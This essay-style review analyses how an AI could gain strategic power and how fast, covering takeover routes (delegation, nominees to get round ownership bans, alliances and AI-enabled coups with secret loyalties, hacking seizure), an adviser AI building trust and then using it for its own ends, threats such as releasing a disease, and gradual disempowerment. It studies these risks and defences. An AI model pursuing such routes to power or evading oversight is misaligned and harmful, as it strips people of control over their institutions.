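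Barak and Edelman take their evidence about human leaders from the Swedish army's cognitive tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average and economists about 1.0. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent, about 3 standard deviations above average.

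Some of the Swedish evidence also supports the other side. Chief executives of firms with 10 to 24 employees scored only 0.4, lower than those who ran bigger companies. Very clever people may also prefer medicine to management, or lack the contacts to become a chief executive. Most importantly, the army did not test the skills that *Not all capabilities will be created equal* lists, such as delegation and coalition building. The scores suggest that high general intelligence isn't enough to make a great strategist, but they don't measure how much a great strategist could achieve.

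Barak and Edelman see little evidence that leadership talent is measurable and transferable in the way chess talent is. Steve Jobs, for example, did far better at Apple than at NeXT, the computer company he founded between his two periods at Apple. Since his results varied so much, a good part of them must have come from his position, his colleagues and luck. An AI could partly make up for bad luck by running a thousand small companies and keeping the ten that worked. A bad position would be harder to make up for, because no amount of planning gives a new company Apple's customers.

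Part of the essay is now out of date. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings. Developers now routinely use it to train language models to write software and carry out long tasks. The essay's prediction about strategy has held up better so far, since the models in CEO-Bench had a lot of trouble with slow feedback.

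Barak and Edelman discuss chess in a footnote, and it is an awkward precedent for their two firms. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess program could consistently beat programs playing alone, but once programs became strong enough, the human presumably added nothing. They reply that the real world is far less predictable than chess. But one reader of their essay pointed out that an AI needs to find only one working plan that humans can't understand, so their argument must rule out all such plans.

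### The limits of prediction

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos theory to strengthen the argument from unpredictability. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. In weather, the standard example, the best simulations do worse after about ten days than a guess based on the local historical climate. A more intelligent forecaster would have the same problem, because the error starts with imperfect measurements.

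AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* works through a simple case. A ball bounces without friction between three discs, each with a radius of 2 centimetres, standing 5 centimetres apart. Each bounce multiplies any error in the ball's position by about five:

error after *N* bounces = initial error × 5^*N*

Suppose a player can place the ball to within the width of an atom, 10^−10 metres. After 12 bounces the error has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. This is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball that should have hit the centre could miss completely. If another player can place the ball only to within a tenth of a millimetre, the error reaches the same size between the third and fourth bounce. The first player is a million times more precise but can predict fewer than nine additional bounces. Even greater precision at launch would not help,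 because under quantum mechanics, fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its speed less certain.

Some stories about AI takeover require the AI to predict human behaviour in great detail. In AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), Heninger and Johnson describe a story in which a confined AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, setting off a chain of events that no human could understand. If each person's reaction amplifies small prediction errors, nobody can plan such a chain. Heninger and Johnson think some important parts of human behaviour are probably unpredictable in this way, which would make it hard to control a person precisely for long. They acknowledge that nobody has settled how chaotic the brain as a whole is.

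*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* replies that the argument from chaos would also imply that humans cannot plan. People do plan, by finding regularities in the world, and there is no particular reason to think they have already found nearly all of them. An agent can also make an unpredictable system predictable. A double pendulum, for example, normally swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright.

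Pinball champions similarly trap the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that return it to them, keeping it away from the chaotic parts of the board. A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* says that control usually works this way, and that only a fool gets into situations that require genius. Another commenter, on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, expects a capable planner to choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable.

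The battery founder can do this too. She can't know the price of lithium in five years, but she can sign a five-year contract at a fixed price. But to get the contract, she needs money and a supplier who believes she will still be in business. Controlling events often takes the resources that a new strategist is trying to acquire, so unpredictability is a bigger obstacle to an AI that starts with little than to one that already runs a large company.

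### When does good advice amount to control?

Barak and Edelman's human chief executive keeps the final decision, so an AI adviser's power depends on how often people follow its suggestions. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, builds an economic model of this in *AI as Strategist* (2025). He uses Eric van den Steen's definition of strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide other choices". In the model, an organisation has several decisions to make, each with a manager. The strategist can either control a decision or announce a recommendation, which the manager follows with probability ρ.

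If *s* is the strategist's chance of being right and *m* is the manager's, then under a recommendation:

chance of the right decision = ρ × *s* + (1 − ρ) × *m*

In one of Gans's examples, an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the product team is right 60 per cent of the time, and the team follows the AI's advice 80 per cent of the time. Decisions are then right 84 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6). They would be right 90 per cent of the time if the AI had full control and 60 per cent of the time without it, so advice alone delivers 24 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 80 per cent of the gain. Gans arrives at only 53 per cent (0.8 × 0.6/0.9), because he values advice that the team follows according to the team's lower confidence. The higher figure seems the better guide to how much the AI changes results.

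Decisions must also fit together. A luxury brand needs a factory that can make luxury goods. In the model, a strategist with worse judgement than the managers can still help by getting them to make compatible choices. Gans suggests that an AI might be unusually good at this, since it could explain the plan to every department at once, whereas a human chief executive has to pass it down through layers of managers.

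The model's main result is that an AI needs formal authority least where it has plenty of data and a visible record of success, because people there already follow it. In another invented example, managers accept an AI's advice on supply chains 85 per cent of the time, but its advice on entering a new market only 40 per cent of the time. They accept a human strategist's advice on the new market 80 per cent of the time. In pricing and logistics, then, an AI could have much of a chief executive's power without holding any office, and requiring a human to sign each decision would restrain it less than one might hope. But an AI might be right about which company to buy or which ally to trust and still achieve little, because people may not follow its advice.

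Gans calls the paper a thought experiment and admits that its division between analytical machines and intuitive humans draws on stereotypes. That division may not last, since AI has already out-argued champion debaters on policy questions. Gans also assumes that the strategist wants the organisation to succeed, so the model does not cover an AI that builds trust with good advice on supply chains and then uses that trust for its own purposes.

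### If everyone can copy the strategy

A brilliant strategy may gain an agent little if its rivals have equally good AI. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set out this idea in 2019 as the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from a proof about board games such as Hex, in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy herself. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

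Christiano's version for AI is looser. Suppose an AI with aims opposed to human interests controls 1 per cent of the world's resources. Humans control the rest, divided equally among 99 groups, and each group has an AI assistant as capable as the hostile AI. Whatever the hostile AI does to gain influence, such as investing, doing research or making alliances, each group can do equally well. All 100 actors are then in the same position, so each can expect to finish with 1 per cent. The groups do not need to know yet what they want to do with their influence, as long as they can decide later.

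These shares are averages, so in a winner-takes-all contest the hostile AI would still have a 1 per cent chance of ending up with the whole world. The argument rules out any strategy that improves on those odds. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* starts from the same picture and observes that humanity currently has all the power and so can lose it only by making a mistake.

One mistake is to rely on assistants that are weaker than the hostile AI or not on their owners' side. Developers may learn to make AI reliable only at tasks whose results they can check. People would then have excellent help with programming but poor help with strategy, while the hostile AI could use all its abilities for itself. Barak and Edelman's advice to favour short-term AI carries this risk. The advice is safe if long-term planning brings little advantage, but if it brings a lot, people will have given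 up the means of copying their rival's strategy. Loyal assistants pose a similar dilemma, because an owner who approves only plans she understands can't copy a plan that is beyond her, while one who approves plans she doesn't understand has to take them on trust.

People may also be slow to delegate. A board that meets once a month will copy a good strategy later than an AI that can change course in an hour, and laws may forbid some kinds of delegation. It may also be too late to copy a rival once the contest has begun. The historian Alan Covey, whose book Dyck also reviews, describes Incas capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder, but the Incas still lost their empire.

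Protecting human values also takes a lot of resources. People need food and breathable air, and they want to enjoy some of their wealth while they are alive. An AI that cares only about its influence a century from now can reinvest everything and move to places where people could not survive. Humans also have to guard their opinions against manipulation, or they may keep their resources but stop using them for what they originally wanted.

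Threats give an advantage to whoever minds destruction least. The hostile AI could threaten to release a disease unless it gets its way. The 99 groups could make the same threat, but theirs would be less believable, because carrying it out would destroy what they care about. This problem is familiar from nuclear deterrence.

### How a modest edge could become dominance

If the copying in Christiano's example is imperfect, a modest advantage in skill still leaves the hostile AI far from dominance after a single contest. Suppose the AI is twice as good as everyone else at turning resources into influence, and that final shares are proportional to resources multiplied by skill. It starts with 1 per cent and finishes with 2/(2 + 99), or about 2 per cent. It would have to be 99 times as good to get half the world in one step.

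If the AI could use the same edge repeatedly, its odds would double each time, and after seven rounds its chance would be about 56 per cent. For that to happen, its rivals would have to keep losing in the same way without learning why, and the AI would have to use each gain to make the next. GPT-5.6 Sol's one-cent price cut would not meet these conditions. A better way of choosing staff or judging allies would last longer, since a rival could watch the results for years without working out how to reproduce them.

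The AI could also grow faster by using other actors' resources. The calculation assumes that each actor uses only its own share, but Cortés took Tenochtitlan with an army supplied almost entirely by his allies. An AI could repeat this only in a divided world, where some groups expected its help to benefit them more than its success would harm them. Those groups would also have to misjudge what it would do after winning. The holders of the other 99 per cent would have to fail to unite against it, although together they could cut off its electricity, freeze its accounts or outlaw its companies.

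Two governments in a serious rivalry might provide these conditions. Each could see the danger of relying on an AI it did not fully control, but might accept its help anyway because the other government was the more urgent threat. The Tlaxcaltecs had fought the Spaniards and knew they were dangerous, but joined them anyway because of the threat from the neighboring Aztec Empire.

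## By what routes could an AI gain control of money, organisations and offices?

An AI could gain a good deal of power by consent, much as Cortés got most of his army from people who chose to join him. People might delegate decisions to it, do business with it or accept it as an ally. Or it could try to seize what it wanted by hacking or force. Each route needs the cooperation of different people, who could refuse at different points. People might also lose control of institutions without any AI planning it.

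### Delegation

People usually begin by delegating small decisions. The battery founder might let an AI reorder office supplies, then choose between quotes for lithium. After a good year she stops reading the quotes. She has agreed to every step, but by the end she does so only by not objecting.

People can already let a personal AI agent spend their money by connecting it to their accounts. They can also disconnect it, so one agent has little power of its own. But if millions of agents run on the same model and it slightly prefers one supplier, they could shift a lot of money to that supplier, and each user would see only a few of the purchases.

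Rivalry can make it hard for governments to take decisions back from AI. Michael Mazarr (2026), in a chapter also titled *AI as Strategist*, like Gans's paper, imagines governments letting AI models guide national strategy, mostly against other governments' models. He had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini play through scenarios and react to one another's moves. The results suggested that AI strategists would make dozens of moves a day, and that even models aware of the risk of escalation could slide towards conflict. Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal because he tried only a few models and scenarios.

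The pace would be a problem even if every move were sensible. An official who spent ten minutes on each of 48 daily moves would need eight hours a day for a single rival. Her government could limit its review to the important moves, but it would probably need an AI to pick them out.

Mazarr thinks leaders may be too arrogant, and too unsure of the results, to ever hand over strategic decisions completely. But he points to evidence of "cognitive surrender", in which people facing a tiring and uncertain problem leave the judgement to an AI. A leader could keep the right to overrule the AI but rarely use it.

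Armies have a further reason to delegate. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* describes an American military strategy whose key measure is "Mean Time to Effect", the time between capturing new data and producing a military response. Human review adds to that time, so the measure encourages commanders to keep it short.

People can take back decisions they have delegated to an AI as long as someone on the staff still knows how to make them and the organisation can tolerate being slower than its rivals. A law requiring human approval would slow every company in a country equally, but not a foreign government.

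### The dispute among AI leaders

In November 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about how much people should delegate to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases it should. Supporters compare this to people driving much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Mills also cited a February interview in which Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI.

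Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of adopting phrases about human control without changing what they build. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. Axios stood by its report.

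Amodei's distinction works for cars but is hard to apply to strategy. Choosing a supplier is a task, yet a few years of such choices determine which companies the battery founder depends on. Long-term strategies also have no equivalent of crashes per million miles, because the results take years and a company gets to try only one. The best argument for handing over decisions is therefore weakest for strategic ones. It may persuade people anyway, because an AI with an excellent record in logistics will seem trustworthy on questions where it has no record.

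Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the industry have already given up on human control. He argues against their outlook in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay based on a Harvard lecture. In the lecture, he said they agree about this future because they share "the intuition that it is inevitable", whether or not they think it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a big AI company who did not want AI to rule humanity but saw no other option once superintelligence existed. This is only one anonymous remark, but if the attitude is common, it could make delegation harder to stop, because people who expect to lose control anyway have little reason to make sacrifices to keep it.

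### Earning and owning

An AI that sells its work needs somewhere to keep the money. The AI that turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi traded for its founder, who could keep the profits. *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (PYMNTS, 2026) explains that agents with digital wallets may be able to negotiate and transact without a human, but cannot be held legally responsible under current American law. In *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* (2026), the lawyer David Hoppe regards this combination as the real problem with such wallets. If an agent cheats a supplier, the supplier has to find a person or company to sue.

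An AI can control money without owning it. Any person or software with the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it. Banks are stricter, since they generally have to check the identity of the people behind an account.

Several American states have moved to rule out legal ownership by AI. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts bills in twelve states since 2022 that deny AI personhood or consciousness or contain related provisions. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed theirs. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which considers such laws premature. Ohio's House Bill 469 would bar AI from owning property or serving as a company's officer, director or manager, according to an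 official analysis by the Ohio Legislature. Any assets associated with an AI would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it.

Delaware, the legal home of most of America's largest companies, may go the other way. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposal to give an AI agent its own legal entity, which could sign contracts, own property and be sued within a supervised trial scheme. *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* (Cawley, 2026) reported in November on a state plan to let an AI set up and run an entire business with only one human.

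With a legal entity, victims would at least know whom to sue. But owners could create such entities at almost no cost, as Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). They could then split their activity among many entities, each with very little capital. If an AI business forms a thousand companies with $1,000 each, someone to whom one company causes $10 million of damage may recover only $1,000. Many entities may also run on the same model, so a single fault could make them all cause harm at once. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports a similar warning from two researchers.

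An AI could get around a ban on ownership by finding a person, or nominee, to own things on its behalf. The nominee might not know that an AI was in charge, since someone who manages a small company by email may never meet its investors. But if the nominee stole the money, the AI could not sue to recover it. It would have to make loyalty more profitable than theft, or use so many nominees that one theft hardly mattered.

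Registries can refuse a company that has no identifiable human behind it, banks can close its accounts and courts can freeze its assets. But they first have to notice that something is wrong, which is difficult when the owner on paper is a real person who follows the law.

### Alliance with a person or faction

A president or general already has the legal authority that an AI lacks. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and coups can fail because too many refuse. If AI could do the work of these soldiers and officials, coup leaders would no longer need to win them over.

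Davidson and colleagues worry about three ways this could happen. A head of state could staff the army and the ministries with AI systems that put one leader's orders above the law. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model, which would behave normally until that person needed it. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves, and so have better strategy, weapons and hacking than anyone who could oppose them.

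Such a group would need fewer accomplices than earlier plotters, but people would still have to buy and install the systems and accept that the systems answered to one person. The best time to stop a coup is therefore before the AI replaces the people who could refuse. Davidson and colleagues want developers to check models for secret loyalties and train them not to assist coups. They also want governments to avoid relying on a single supplier for military AI.

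In this analysis humans give the orders. One commenter doubted that they would stay in charge, because a leader who relies on AI to seize power can't easily use humans to control the AI at the same time. But the commenter also noted that if AI systems took over a country and handed it straight to the person who instructed them, the developers would seem to have succeeded in making the systems obedient.

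An AI with plans of its own might prefer to keep a president in office and rule through him, as Pizarro at first ruled through the captive Inca emperor Atahualpa. Officials would be more likely to obey a familiar president than a machine, and the president would have good reasons to hide how much he depended on the AI.

### Seizure

An AI that hacks into a system needs nobody's consent at the start. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for AI development, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). By December, the best models could take over a hardened company network that nobody was defending. But an intruder gains only what the system controls, and often keeps it only until someone notices.

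An AI that got into the battery company's network could copy the designs, and the founder would have no way to make them secret again. It could send payments, though the bank might freeze or reverse them. It could also issue orders in her name, which would work until an employee checked with her. To keep what it had taken, the AI would still need the cooperation of people willing to trade with it, hold property for it or obey it.

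Force is similarly limited as long as armed machines depend on people for fuel, ammunition and repairs. An AI that took over such machines could do terrible damage, but to hold a country it would need people to keep supplying them, willingly or under threat. Defenders can keep weapons off shared networks, confirm orders through a separate channel and practise running essential services by hand.

### Gradual disempowerment

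*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control without any AI seeking power. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because all three have always needed human work and cooperation. A government has reason to want healthy, educated citizens because it taxes their earnings and recruits them as soldiers and clerks. If AI did that work better and more cheaply, the government would have less reason to look after them.

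States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. They depend less on taxing their citizens and can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect. AI could reduce a government's dependence on people more than oil does, because it could also replace police and soldiers, who can refuse orders and whom no government can safely antagonise too much.

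They make a similar argument about culture. A movement that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which has limited how harmful ideologies could become. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, a destructive ideology could survive without healthy human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, markets and public opinion can influence one another in ways that work against people, as well as keep one another in check. Tobacco companies, for instance, used their wealth to shape both laws and attitudes. Fixing one system may also weaken another. For example, if AI took most jobs and the state supported everyone from AI profits, people would keep an income but depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

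In a comfortable outcome, people might stay rich and go on voting while politicians relied on AI to draft laws and explain them. In a worse one, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many struggled to afford necessities. Either could happen without anyone wanting it, because companies and governments that don't automate fall behind competitors that do.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

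*Gradual Disempowerment* may overstate how much democracy depends on the state's need for workers and taxpayers. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and has remained one. Governments also spend heavily on pensioners, who vote but do little paid work. These cases suggest that strong institutions can survive when citizens lose economic leverage. But Norway is only a partial test, because oil never replaced its police officers or civil servants.

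Loyal AI assistants, like those in Christiano's strategy-stealing example, could also warn people that they were losing influence and help them respond. Kulveit and colleagues reply that even if every AI followed its instructions, society as a whole could drift away from what people want. A warning would help only if people could then agree to act. Fishing fleets have often kept fishing a stock they knew was collapsing, because any boat that stopped would leave more fish for the others.

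*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while humans lose power. This assumption is questionable, because AI development relies on chip factories, electricity grids and courts that investors trust. If these broke down, progress might stall and give people time to recover. This is a serious problem for scenarios in which AI wears institutions down until they collapse. It is less of a problem for the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues, in which institutions might run very efficiently but no longer for people's benefit.

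*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether civilisation still organises itself around human flourishing, and suggests that the decline may have begun long before AI. But the argument for gradual disempowerment can hold even if institutions were never good, because it assumes only that their dependence on people has limited how bad they could become. Even totalitarian states, for example, have had to find people to staff their secret police.

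Ball objected at Harvard that if believers in the silent consensus had been told five or ten years ago what today's AI can do, they would have predicted far more unemployment and loss of human control than has occurred. This is good evidence against a rapid collapse of human influence, but the early stage of a slow decline might look much the same. Ball conceded that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window".

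### Which of these changes could people see and reverse?

| Route | Whose cooperation it needs | Visibility | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Everyone who hands over a decision | Each handover is easy to see, the total is not | High at first, lower once skilled staff have left |
| Earning and owning | Customers, and usually a legal owner | Payments leave records, but a nominee can hide who is in charge | High while courts can find and freeze the assets |
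| Alliance | A leader, and the people who install the systems | Low during preparation, high afterwards | Low once AI has replaced soldiers and officials |
| Seizure | Nobody at first, suppliers later | A theft may stay hidden, but open force cannot | High for accounts and machines, very low for copied secrets |
| Gradual disempowerment | Millions of people who don't intend the result | Low, especially if people are getting richer | Single steps are reversible, the whole may not be |

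Seizure is the route most likely to provoke an immediate response, so it is a poor choice for an AI that still depends on people. A patient AI would probably start with delegation and combine it with other routes. The battery company's trusted AI adviser could recommend creating subsidiaries, then recommend their directors, and later offer to help a minister who wanted a new factory in her district. Each proposal might be good for the company, and the founder could approve all of them without seeing how many people had come to rely on the adviser.

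Gradual disempowerment would make it easier for an AI to gain control. The AI would meet less resistance in a government that had already replaced most of its officials with AI systems, and it might need to win over only the few people who still gave the orders.

Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at RAND, asks in *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) how people would know they were starting to lose their agency. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount that AI spends without supervision. These figures could easily miss the problem, because a company would probably count an AI's decision as human if the founder signed it without reading it. The company would learn more by switching the AI off for a week and seeing whether the staff could still run the business.

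## How quickly could such a system gain influence?

People would have many chances to change course if they became dependent on AI over twenty years, but if it took eighteen months, a parliament might not even finish its hearings on the subject. The speed depends on how long AI takes to get from human-level to superhuman strategic skill, and how long an AI with that skill then takes to gain money, allies and authority. These intervals could differ greatly. For example, a developer might train an AI with superhuman strategic skill in a few months, then wait ten years for boards and ministries to act on its advice.

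### AI research that speeds itself up

The main reason to expect superhuman skill soon after human-level skill is the intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a machine better than itself, which could then do the same.

The modern version appears in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They concentrate on software, because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Their model has one central equation:

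d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help at any one time, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software means more researchers or better ones, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of software quality is then:

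(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(λ−β)

where *c* is a constant. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. Researchers usually state this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β is the "returns to research effort". In words, each improvement must add research capacity faster than it uses up the easy ideas. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if it is less than 1, progress slows down.

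Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from the history of three subfields of AI and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying figures (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01) and find that each doubling of software quality would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. They assume the first takes 4.5 months, roughly today's pace. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast. Software quality would have doubled nine times by then, which would take 40 months at today's pace. The explosion would therefore have saved only about two years up to that point, and most of its effect would come afterwards.

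The estimates of *r* are shaky. For two of the three subfields, the 90 per cent interval includes values below 1, at which there would be no explosion. The estimates also come from years in which computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. The average for λ, 1.40, looks odd too. It implies that doubling the staff makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. Setting λ to 1 and keeping *r* the same would delay the tenfold speed-up from 17 months to about 23. The timing therefore depends less on λ than on whether *r* exceeds 1.

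The calculation also leaves out several possible obstacles. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Chan and colleagues report that an explosion from software alone looks impossible if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to. A few tasks that AI can't do could also delay the rest of the work.

To account for the uncertainty, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden ran a similar model many times with different assumptions. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), they estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises models of this kind for using a single number to represent both cheaper AI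 and more capable AI. The difference matters a great deal for strategy, because cheaper AI would let a company run more negotiators without making them more skilled.

### How long does each round take?

Taken literally, the equation implies that software quality reaches infinity on a definite date if λ is greater than β. Probably nobody in the field expects this. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that the result comes partly from treating improvement as continuous. Real AI systems improve in steps. A model helps design its successor, the developer trains the successor, and only then can it begin its own work. Ord calls the length of this loop the generation time.

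If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, quality can never become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is. Growth can still be faster than exponential. Suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. Ord points out that continuing this pattern would never produce infinite growth in a finite time, although under many economic models it would be a sign of runaway growth.

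Each round of AI improvement probably has a minimum duration. The largest training runs now take three months or more, although developers can improve a finished model much faster than that. Ord thinks progress during an intelligence explosion might accelerate while AI replaced slow human research, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off as it approached some limit. This would still be dangerous, because even if AI only made research ten times as fast, society would have to absorb a decade of progress every year.

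Ord also argues that a few months of measurements can neither confirm nor rule out a coming explosion, because whether growth runs away depends on how the whole process behaves.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) that an intelligence explosion is unlikely. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) list his article as one of two that may make the strongest case against the idea. Thorstad thinks a claim this extraordinary needs much better evidence than its supporters have offered. Ideas usually get harder to find. By one estimate, doubling the density of computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Progress can also get stuck on one slow step or run into physical limits. And performance tends to grow much more slowly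 than the resources behind it. For decades, computing power increased exponentially while the ratings of chess programs rose by a roughly constant amount each year.

The models already allow for ideas getting harder to find, through β, so the disagreement on this point is about how large β is. The chess example is weaker than it looks because, as Ord explains, a chess rating is a logarithm of the odds of winning. Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so steady progress in ratings is exponential progress in the odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one, but a company facing an AI competitor would probably care more about how often it loses than about the logarithm of the odds.

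Thorstad disputes the claim that AI will quickly become vastly more intelligent than people. An AI could become strategically superhuman with much less intelligence than that, because it only has to overtake the best human groups. If today's models are a few years of ordinary progress away from that level, they could reach it without an intelligence explosion. Thorstad's objections would then apply to how far AI could surpass the best human strategists, but not to when it would pass them.

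### What METR found at Anthropic

Until recently, there was little direct evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. A small team had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and had interviewed about 15 of its employees.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers,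 the figure was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

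A doubling of overall progress suggests that the research work itself has become much more than twice as fast. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that AI assistance does not directly give a company more chips or data. It speeds up only the research work, which has diminishing returns.

The result surprised some specialists. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its own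 safety policy. The company had said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it stated in an amended securities filing that it had done so, because of what it expected from future models.

METR's finding is good evidence that the feedback loop has begun, but weak evidence about strategic ability, because the index measures tasks with clear answers and progress on those may not carry over. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, earned less from its simulated vending machine than its predecessor did. Ord argues that much recent progress has come from rewarding models for answers that a computer can check, so even unlimited computing power might not make AI excellent at work that can't be checked this way.

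### Can an AI learn strategy without people?

A related problem is how the AI would get practice with people. In the fast research loop that Weinstein-Raun considered in *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, it would have to learn about them from records of what others did instead of from the results of its own actions. An AI can read every memoir by a company founder in an afternoon, but to find out whether its own plan for keeping a nervous investor would work, it has to try the plan and wait.

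This waiting matters more as research speeds up. In a laboratory working at ten times today's pace, an AI that tested a one-year business plan would get the result after the laboratory's other work had advanced by ten years' worth of progress at today's pace. In Ord's terms, the generation time for strategic skill might be a year or longer even if the generation time for programming had fallen to days.

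A developer could reduce the delay by having a thousand copies each run a small company. Together they would collect a thousand company-years of experience every year, far more than any executive gets in a career. This works less well for lessons that depend on events happening in sequence, such as how an ally behaves after ten years of kept promises. The developer could also simulate the companies, with other AIs playing the investors and suppliers, but a model trained that way may learn to exploit flaws in the simulation, such as gullible suppliers.

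Human strategists also get little practice. A general may fight in only two or three wars, and few politicians form more than a handful of governments. They do well anyway because people learn a lot from each experience and from reading about other people's. An AI that learned as efficiently might need only a few years of real practice. Weinstein-Raun is probably right to doubt that a lack of live humans to practice with would keep AI below the superhuman level, but it could still delay superhuman strategic skill until some years after superhuman programming.

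### From skill to a large share of the world

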